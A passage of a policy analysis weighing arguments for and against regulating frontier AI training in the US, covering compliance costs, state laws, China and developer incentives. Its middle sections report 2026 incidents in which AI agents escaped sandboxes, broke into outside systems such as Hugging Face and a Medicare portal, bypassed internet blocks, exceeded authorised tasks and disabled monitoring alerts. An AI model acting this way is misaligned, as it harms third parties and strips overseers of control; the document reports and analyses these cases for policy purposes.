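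The procurement figure is also shaky. Multiplying 15% by 20% is right only if an extra 20 workers in every 100 take up AI. Arnon cites a survey in which 26.4% of American workers used generative AI at work in late 2024. Raising that share by a fifth would add about five workers in every 100, which cuts the saving from $39 billion to roughly $10 billion. Consultants probably use AI more than the average worker, so Wagener's assumptions would give a somewhat higher figure than that.

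The total depends heavily on the growth forecast. Wagener describes Penn Wharton's as the most conservative of the leading estimates, but a table in Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) includes one by the economist Daron Acemoglu of just 0.7% over ten years. With that forecast, Wagener's method would give about $260 billion in revenue. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he had put the total savings at up to $269 billion. The revenue part then grew from $204 billion to $561 billion because he used a different growth forecast and added up the gains differently, not because he had new evidence about what state laws do.

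Hardly any of this concerns frontier training. The estimate covers 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 up to 10 July, so it excludes SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which became law later. The delays Wagener describes, such as those from building different product features for each state, affect companies that sell or use AI tools.

Other large estimates have the same limitation. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, warn that the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030. They extrapolate from a projection for Colorado's original AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, estimates that another bill on automated decisions would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade. For Europe, *Computational Compliance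 for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a figure of up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, but that estimate is from 2021, before the EU added duties for general-purpose models.

### What training rules cost the firms they cover

The available estimates for training rules are far smaller, and they come largely from critics. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examined the Commerce Department's proposed quarterly reports, which the department expected to take 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. CCIA and the Chamber of Commerce told the department that this was much too low. Rinehart then used three AI models to estimate the first-year burden. Their estimates ranged from 280 hours per company to 1,140, which is a little over half of one person's working year.

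Rinehart used the same method on the RAISE Act in June 2025, when the bill still required outside audits and banned releasing models that posed unreasonable risks. The AI models estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Asking chatbots is a weak way to estimate compliance time, as the wide ranges suggest. But Rinehart opposes the law, and the version he tested was stricter than SB 53 or the final RAISE Act, so his figures are unlikely to understate the work either law requires.

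The highest of those estimates, 2,810 hours, is still a small expense for the companies concerned. California's official economists used a wage of about $100 an hour for lawyers when they estimated the cost of a different set of rules. At that rate, the work would cost roughly $283,000. Outside lawyers at $1,000 an hour would cost $2.8 million. SB 53's heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, so even $2.8 million would be only 0.6% of the smallest covered company's revenue.

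Besides taking hours of work, complying with the rules may delay a release while a company's lawyers check a report. SB 53 also penalises large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation, so companies cannot be sure what would break the law. Even if SB 53 were repealed, however, developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice would still have to write a similar framework for European officials.

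Whether these rules save more than they cost depends on how much they reduce the chance of a disaster. Nobody has measured that, but the reduction needed to break even can be calculated. Suppose 15 companies each spent $2.8 million a year, or $42 million in total. The rules would break even if they cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 4.2 percentage points, which would be a large effect for a disclosure law. For a $100 billion disaster, a cut of 0.042 points, or about 1 in 2,400, would be enough. The cost case for SB 53 therefore depends mostly on very large disasters, which leads back to the dispute over premise 1. Even a small cost would be wasted if published safety plans did not change what companies do.

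### Premise 3: differing state laws multiply the cost

Trump has demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in S&P Global, 2025). Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter to Congress from several organisations, asks for temporary preemption while legislators work on a national framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, opposed the 2025 moratorium but grants that preemption would in principle give developers consistent rules and simpler compliance.

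The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on whether the laws contradict each other or only overlap. When two laws contradict each other, a company cannot obey both and may have to leave a state. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gave an example at a panel in December 2026: online safety laws that make companies verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do it. When laws overlap, a company can follow the strictest one everywhere.

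State laws on frontier models mostly overlap. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the same models and have identical scope, apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's law. CSIS found the same core duties in the Illinois law and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

The state laws still differ in some ways. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. Illinois requires outside audits, while California only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. A developer can satisfy all three states by hiring an auditor and meeting the shortest deadlines. In effect, Illinois then sets the audit rule for the whole country. People in other states might reasonably object to Illinois making that decision, but the added cost is roughly that of one audit.

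The patchwork of state laws could get worse. Wagener predicts that each state will pass two or three AI laws a year, each conflicting with another state's, and Bloomberg Government also expects a patchwork of frontier laws if Congress does nothing, according to its *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. So far, though, states writing frontier laws have tended to copy one another. Audits probably carry the greatest risk of a real contradiction, since two states could require auditors to apply incompatible standards.

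Some supporters of preemption also hope that courts will limit the states. Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, told the House Judiciary Committee about an article from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz on the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts sometimes read the clause to forbid state laws that burden such trade far more than they help local people. If courts struck down state AI laws on that ground, Congress could still impose the same duties.

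The premise therefore supports a single national rule, which could be lenient or strict. Schruers made a similar point on the panel, saying, "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective." Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. A federal floor like the one in the rewritten FRONTIER Act would produce less uniformity than a ceiling, because states could still add their own requirements.

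### Premise 4: slower training hands the lead to China

According to CSIS, the administration has organised its AI policy around winning the AI race, particularly against China. The Carnegie Endowment likewise notes that the administration wants to remove "barriers" to American leadership. Supporters reason that advanced AI will bring military and economic power, so a country that falls behind may not catch up. In their view, the safety benefits of a domestic rule are irrelevant if a rival government ends up controlling the most powerful models.

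Competition with China is a reason to remove a particular rule only if the rule delays American training long enough to matter relative to the American lead. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The estimate uses benchmark scores of released models, so it excludes models that companies in either country had not released. It is also an average over three years, so today's gap could be narrower or wider.

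A long compulsory pause would matter a great deal with a lead of that size. A 45-day emergency order under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would equal about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and a 90-day order about two-fifths. But such an order would apply to one company's model, while its American competitors could continue. A general ban on training runs above a certain size would stop all of these companies, but it would not restrict China unless China agreed to a matching limit.

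Disclosure duties are different because a company can carry them out while training continues, with lawyers and safety staff writing the framework. SB 53 requires public reports at release, so any delay they cause would come after training. None of the cost estimates above includes a delayed training run. American companies have also kept producing more capable models, including Mythos, since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. This is only weak evidence that the law hasn't slowed them, because nobody can observe how fast they would have moved without it, but a large slowdown would probably have been visible.

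Chinese developers also face rules. Most public chatbots need a security assessment and registration, and China's 2023 measures on generative AI make providers responsible for the legality of their training data, including intellectual property and consent for personal information. The measures also require outputs to respect "core socialist values". They exempt research and models that a company does not offer to the public. Chinese law thus burdens developers in ways that American law does not, largely to control political content, but it leaves the training of unreleased models fairly free. An American supporter of deregulation could reasonably say that these rules do little to slow the largest Chinese training runs.

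Some training rules may protect the American lead. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of the best American model, it gets the results of a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars without needing the chips. The AI Action Plan itself warns that malicious actors could steal advanced AI. A duty to secure the weights might slow researchers down by tightening access controls, but it also makes it harder for a competitor to catch up quickly, so it could be worth having under premise 4.

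### Premise 5: compliance entrenches the largest firms

Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI start-ups, has argued since 2024 that heavy regulation favours big technology companies over what it calls "Little Tech". The economic reasoning is sound, within limits. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A compliance cost of $2.8 million is 0.6% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but less than 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion.

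Lawmakers have tried to avoid burdening smaller start-ups by setting thresholds. The California committee added a revenue test to SB 53 for this purpose. It proposed $100 million, and the final law reserves the heaviest duties for companies above $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that neither California's law nor New York's applies to small developers. Some start-ups and investors supported New York's RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The act's author, Bores, argues in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that minimum standards do not have to harm innovation, and cites New York's cybersecurity rules.

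If anything, a revenue threshold gives smaller companies an advantage, since they escape duties that their largest competitors have to meet. But a start-up that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must still publish a report at release and report serious incidents. Because SB 53 also counts fine-tuning, a small company that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model may be unsure whether it counts as a frontier developer. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objects to compute-based triggers in general, arguing that they may cover harmless systems and miss smaller risky ones.

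The behaviour of the largest companies is ambiguous evidence about whether regulation protects them from competition. If state rules did so, one would expect these companies to welcome them, yet CCIA lobbies for preemption on their behalf. But a large company might oppose state laws and still want a federal law that it helped to design. OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules that preempt the states is as consistent with that motive as with a sincere interest in safety.

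Open-weight developers worry more specifically about laws that hold them responsible for what happens to a model after release. Once they publish a model's weights, they cannot shut down other people's copies or stop users from removing the safeguards, so these laws are much harder on them than on a company that keeps its weights private. For example, SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models could have kept a developer from publishing weights. SB 53 has no such ban. It requires open-weight developers, like other developers, to describe a model's risks and how they handled them.

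### Which rules each premise counts against

People often present the five premises together as reasons to repeal "AI regulation", but they support repealing different kinds of rules. The table sorts them by kind of rule, given the evidence above.

| Premise | Disclosure and reporting on training | Licences for training or bans on it | Broad rules on AI products and uses | Separate state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
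| 1. Harm is too speculative | Somewhat | Strongly | Little | No more than against federal ones |
| 2. Costs exceed savings | Little | Possibly strongly; no estimate above covers them | Most of the evidence is here | Where they add to the cost |
| 3. State laws multiply costs | Little so far | Only if states adopt them | More, since these laws vary more | Strongly |
| 4. China takes the lead | Little | Strongly | Little, unless they reduce investment in training | Only if they delay training |
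| 5. Large firms benefit | Little, with revenue thresholds | Strongly | Yes, where small firms are covered | Yes, through repeated fixed costs |

Premises 1 and 4 both weigh more against training rules than against other AI laws, though premise 4 does so mainly for licences and bans. Premise 1 does so because training rules depend on forecasts of disaster, which can be called speculative. Broad AI laws mostly deal with harms that have already happened, such as biased decisions and fake intimate images. Premise 1 also has some force against disclosure and reporting duties like those in SB 53, where the other four premises have little. A critic of SB 53 should therefore concentrate on premise 1, although public argument is more often about costs and the patchwork of state laws.

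Premises 4 and 5 are serious arguments against a licence or a ban. Either could delay a training run for months, and a small company has less money to live on while it waits for an official's decision. These premises hardly apply to a duty to publish a safety plan or report an accident. Supporters of premise 2, who cite figures in the hundreds of billions, are arguing about laws that apply to ordinary businesses across the economy. Premise 3 is an argument for Congress to act.

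A legislator could accept most of this argument and still support some rules on training. She might oppose Colorado's original law as too costly, reject licensing because of China, and prefer one national standard to many, but still vote for a federal version of SB 53. To oppose that too, she would have to believe that the risk of a very large disaster is negligible, that disclosure would do nothing to reduce it, or that a light rule would lead to heavier ones later.

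## Whether training is dangerous before a model is released

Many opponents of training rules want governments to "regulate use, not development", punishing people who do harm with AI and leaving companies free to build models as they like. Supporters of training rules therefore have to show that advanced models can cause grave harm, and that some of the danger arises before release, when a model has no customers whose use the law could regulate.

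### The case for regulating only use

Matt Perault, who works on AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), set out the position in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (January 2025), starting from precedent. No single law governs how companies build computers, but someone who commits a crime with a computer is liable. Congress helped the early internet grow without regulating the protocols that carry web pages and email. No legislature has written a special code for making hammers, but the law punishes a person who attacks someone with one.

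He also argues that training rules do little to protect anyone. Fraud and civil rights violations are illegal whatever tool the offender uses, so a duty on the developer does not change the offender's liability. Perault would rather governments spend money on enforcement, such as by training prosecutors to build cases involving AI. He accepts new laws where there is evidence of a risk and the benefits exceed the costs. In a16z's podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Perault and two colleagues add that rules on development are hard to define and easy to evade. They would focus on harmful uses until researchers better understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people could already do.

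This argument fits most AI harms well. When a scammer clones someone's voice, the harm begins with the scammer, and the police can investigate afterwards. The argument works less well for products that can cause accidents during production. Governments license explosives factories and inspect laboratories that handle dangerous viruses because a mistake there can hurt people who never bought or used anything made there. Whether training is more like making hammers or making explosives is a factual question, and Perault wrote before most of the relevant evidence existed.

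### Routes to harm before release

Companies now train many models as agents, which carry out long tasks by running code, searching the web and operating other software. An agent in training normally works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting outside systems. If the sandbox fails, the agent can act on other people's computers long before the model is released.

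According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in several of the company's training runs gained unauthorised internet access in May and June 2026. Reinforcement learning can make such behaviour worse if cheating earns a good score. OpenAI found that attempts to probe beyond the limits of a task became more common during one of the runs, and that training then reinforced them. OpenAI never intended to release these research models, so a law that took effect at release would not have covered them.

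Internal use is a second source of danger. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person several days (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). A model that does this work needs access to the company's code and computers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a limited group of staff used a model built for long tasks and saw kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and built better monitoring. When OpenAI replayed some of the same situations, the new monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity.

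A thief could also copy the weights. The copy would lack the protections that run on the company's servers, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and the company might not yet have finished training the model to refuse those requests. A use rule would still forbid whatever the thief did next, but a foreign intelligence service has little reason to fear an American court. OpenAI did not report any theft of weights in its account of the July incident, but it did report that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, which suggests that a capable human intruder might have done the same.

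Finally, developers do not choose a model's abilities one by one, so they often discover a dangerous ability only when they test the trained model. An undiscovered ability harms nobody while the weights sit on a server. The danger comes through the other routes, because staff protect a model according to what they think it can do and may protect it too lightly. Testing adds to this risk. To measure how well a model can attack computers, testers usually turn off the filters that would stop it, so the model has the fewest restrictions before they know what it can do. OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards for this reason in July.

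A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them if it later discovers that the model is dangerous. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon reach abilities comparable to those of its July models. The company sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this warning. Publishing weights is a form of release, so a legislature could require tests beforehand without regulating the training run.

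### What the most capable models can do

The evidence of dangerous ability is strongest for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has AI agents try to break into simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In one set of tests, described by OpenAI, the institute told agents which simulated networks they could attack and asked them to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the model's cyber filters to measure its underlying ability. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports 19 recorded actions that went beyond what the institute had authorised, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

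In September 2026 the institute reported on tests of a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released, again with the filters off. Astra attacked the software supply chain, meaning software that other organisations rely on, and completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for this attack, and its targets were outside the assignment. The tests were simulated, so they cannot show how well the attack would have worked against a company with staff watching its network.

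OpenAI reached a similar view on 1 September, when it named Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. This is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities. The 2025 version of the framework describes a Critical model roughly as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It calls for safeguards on such models during development as well as at release. OpenAI has since gone further, saying after July that it was applying safeguards earlier in training and across more internal testing. OpenAI's own rating is weak evidence taken alone, because a company can benefit from advertising how powerful its product is. But the institute's tests are independent of OpenAI, and the July agents found previously unknown flaws in real systems.

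The evidence on biological weapons is much less clear. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant. If the groups were roughly equal in size, about four people succeeded in the AI group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain that too.

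The trial leaves open whether newer models help novices and whether any model helps people who already have training and money. Anthropic addressed the second question in its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, a document on the model's abilities and risks. It concluded that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it did not reach the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is Anthropic's own assessment, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models to compare it with.

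There is good evidence that advanced models can cause grave harm through cyberattacks. The claim that they can do so through biological weapons is plausible but unproven, so a legislator who relies on it is acting on a prediction.

### The incidents of 2026

The table sorts the main incidents by the stage at which they happened. "Evaluation" means a test of the model by its developer or an outside body.

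| Incident | Stage | What happened | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, June | Evaluation, according to OpenAI | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered an Australian government portal without authorisation | The agent read non-public files; OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records |
| Hugging Face, July | Evaluation, after related behaviour in training | OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into a platform that hosts AI models and datasets | The agents took credentials and limited private data |
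| Three organisations, disclosed by Anthropic in July | Evaluation | Claude models attacked real systems during tests that should have been simulations | One model downloaded user data and deleted records, another compromised unrelated accounts, and real systems installed harmful software from a third |
| OpenAI's long-task model, described in July | Internal use | The model took actions that staff had not wanted | No damage to outsiders reported |
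| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Training | An agent got around a block on internet access to seek help from an outside chatbot | None reported |
| Epoch AI's website, October | After release, in an outside experiment | Agents in a research company's test repeatedly probed the real site | Heavy unwanted traffic, and messages from agents posing as staff |

It is unclear whether the Medicare case occurred during training or evaluation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it occurred during evaluation, while BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* places it in a training exercise. The difference matters for a statute that regulates only one of these stages, but less for the argument about use, because the model was unreleased in both accounts.

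Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a person's private information on an outside system. OpenAI's review of its past activity also found many more incidents than the table shows. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that by 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations, including governments and universities, about what its models had done during training and evaluation. By early October it had told more than 100. Some incidents affected OpenAI's own customers. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) describes how agents posted users' images to outside hosting sites and OpenAI then worked to have the images removed. OpenAI still considers Hugging Face the most severe case.

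These incidents show that harm occurs before release. Because OpenAI found them by searching its records of training and evaluation, they cannot show that harm is more common before release than after. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. That count depends on what people choose to report, and the published figure does not separate incidents before release from those after it.

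The October experiment shows that a model can still cause problems after release. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents to find answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and told them never to give up. About 40 agents sent 36,411 requests to Epoch AI's site in three hours, even though the safeguards in the model's public interface were on. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI did not independently confirm this.

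### Did faulty tests cause the incidents?

A sceptic can fairly object that many of these tests were badly set up. Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake, and in some cases the testers had told them that everything was a simulation. The UK institute had not told agents how they could use the open internet, and it considers this a possible cause of what followed. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at a security company distinguishes these configuration errors from cases in which models exploited weaknesses to escape isolation. The manager also welcomes that the problems came to light in controlled tests rather than in a criminal campaign.

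The Hugging Face incident belongs to the second group. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and intended it to be isolated, but the agents got out through flaws that were unknown at the time. The tasks also made trouble more likely. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and refused to join it.

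OpenAI's later experiments suggest that ordinary precautions would have helped a lot. Models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved that monitoring knowing what had happened, so it would probably do well on a replay of the same events.

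This evidence weakens the case for banning large training runs, since much less burdensome measures seem to remove most of the danger that these incidents revealed. But it strengthens the case for regulating models before release. In July the public was better protected from the product OpenAI sold than from the model it kept internal, and a rule that applied only at release would not have covered the internal model.

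Better precautions do not always work either. OpenAI had tightened its controls before the September training run, and its safety case assumed that the agent could not reach the live internet. The agent bypassed its internet restrictions, even though the training process had already been penalising this kind of behaviour. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run was expected to stop automatically but did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI abandoned the model and paused other work on its most capable ones.

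### How far the incidents fell short of a catastrophe

None of these incidents came near SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the effect of the Medicare breach "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The agents were looking for answers to test questions, and the damage was a by-product. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

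The absence of malice is only partly reassuring, because an agent with a harmless goal can evidently do a lot of damage if it misunderstands what the goal requires. How much damage it does depends on which computers it reaches. Most of the agents in the July incident already had the answers that OpenAI's test required, but they continued their attack for days because they had read about a stricter version of the test and wrongly believed that it applied to them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has warned that similar events could occur in financial markets.

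Still, a small accident does not prove that a large one is likely. For something like the Hugging Face break-in to become a disaster, agents would have to reach a system on which lives or very large sums of money depend, and both the developer and the system's owner would have to fail to stop them in time. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how probable that is. The incidents do show that the first step, an escape from a test environment into someone else's computers, happens at leading companies. They also give developers a chance to fix their controls before models become more capable.

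### Whether computer-crime law is enough

Supporters of use rules also answer that a company running an agent is itself using AI, and that breaking into computers is already illegal. On that reading, the slogan covers training and testing too, and no new statute is needed.

A lawsuit in California may test this. On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under the state's computer-crime statute over the Hugging Face break-in. As Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains, the complaint also cites a section of California's Civil Code, in force since January, that stops defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

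The nonprofit suing OpenAI faces obstacles. It accuses OpenAI of accessing the computers "knowingly and without permission", and OpenAI can reply that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing at Hugging Face until after the break-in. The Civil Code section removes one defence but probably does not prove knowledge. OpenAI's admission that an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May may help the nonprofit somewhat. The nonprofit must also show that it has a right to sue. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) notes that the group was not a victim, as far as it knows, and relies on the state's unfair competition law, which normally requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. Hugging Face was a victim but has indicated that it will not take legal action.

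Existing law also depends on someone discovering the incident. The Medicare breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, using an address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known without that email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). OpenAI told the hearing that it would welcome compulsory reporting of such incidents.

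A reporting rule would address this weakness if it covered incidents in which nobody was hurt. SB 53's rule would often exclude them, because the law generally counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers models that deceive their developers, but only when the deception shows a markedly greater risk of catastrophe.

Liability is a poor substitute for preventing the largest harms. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company no reason to guard against damages beyond what it could pay, and compensation can't undo mass casualties. But OpenAI could easily afford to compensate the victims of an incident like the one at Hugging Face, so ordinary liability might work well in such cases if victims were willing to sue.

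Courts could also use existing law to regulate training. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for an injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. Apart from any First Amendment objection, a judge would have to decide which third parties may approve the guardrails and what the guardrails must achieve, so a developer that wants predictable rules could reasonably prefer a statute.

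## Whether developers would be careful enough without rules

The danger an AI model poses before release is a reason for legal duties only if companies would otherwise take too little care and the duties would make them take more. An economic argument about incentives suggests that companies would take too little care, and their behaviour in 2026 partly supports it. It is harder to judge whether legal duties would make them more careful, because current laws require little of a company while it trains a model.

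### Why a company might skip a worthwhile precaution

A developer pays for its own precautions, but outsiders would suffer most of the damage from a serious accident. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on preventing such an accident. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality.

Suppose that a precaution would cost a company $200 million and cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The company can lose at most $10 billion, because a loss of that size would bankrupt it.

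- Average saving to society: 0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million
- Average saving to the company: 0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million

The precaution is worth much more than it costs, but taking it would leave the company $150 million worse off on average, so the company doesn't take it.

The result depends heavily on how much the company can lose. A company with more than $40 billion at stake would take the precaution out of self-interest, and the largest developers have far more than that. Anthropic's planned share offering could value it at about $1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The example therefore fits a smaller developer better than Anthropic. Still, a large company might expect to avoid paying for much of the damage. If it expected to pay for only a fifth, the precaution would save it $100 million, and the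 company would skip it. Some of the disasters that safety advocates fear would also cost more than any company is worth.

Competition can lead even a company with plenty to lose to skip a worthwhile precaution. For a developer with $60 billion at stake, the same $200 million precaution saves $300 million and is worth taking. But if it also delays a release by a month, and customers worth $150 million in profit move to a rival, the total cost rises to $350 million and the developer skips it. Most of that $150 million is no loss to society, because the rival gains it. If every developer had to take the precaution, customers would have no reason to move and this developer would take it willingly, so a company can sincerely support a rule that it would not follow alone.

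Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. Few businesses would buy an agent that might attack their computers. But this pressure is weakest before release, when a model has no customers. In a November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General alleges that the company puts safeguards in the models it releases but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" during training and experiments. Some tests require switching off filters, but the externality argument is about how much OpenAI spends on containing the model while they are off.

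Accidents can also come from ignorance. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through flaws the company did not know about, and a bigger safety budget might not have found them. But the state says OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had already got out. If that is right, the failure was at least partly a lack of care, which a legal duty can reduce.

### What companies have done voluntarily

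Developers held back several times in 2026, although no law required it. One of them also withdrew its most important promise to hold back.

| Month | Company | Decision | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate | Concern about losing ground to competitors |
| August | OpenAI | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in |
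| August | Anthropic | Announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments | Its models' attacks on real organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Paused most work with its most capable models that involved tools | An agent's escape from its restrictions during training |
| September | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks |

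OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters reported the news about GPT-6.1 Astra in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A company loses sales and time when it holds back a flagship model, so these decisions are evidence against the crudest version of the externality argument, in which developers ignore harm to outsiders.

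In most of these cases, though, the company paused only after its models had got past its controls. The exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, where OpenAI acted on test results before releasing the model. This case is the best evidence that a developer can be careful in advance.

The companies were also under legal pressure. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT and filed a motion in September to restrict new models, after which an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI attributed the pause to the escaped agent, and the motion may have had nothing to do with it. But the episode can't show how a developer would behave with no lawsuit or new statute to fear.

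Anthropic's February decision looks like the racing effect in the example. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous abilities, used to promise a pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause at certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

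There is also some evidence of how careful developers are day to day. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. Automated monitoring may be the only practical way to watch thousands of agents at once, but a developer that depends on it needs to make sure the agents cannot disable it.

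### Slowing down by agreement

Companies that fear losing ground to rivals could agree to slow down together. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), with three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. One large company that stays out can undo an agreement, because the others lose customers to it.

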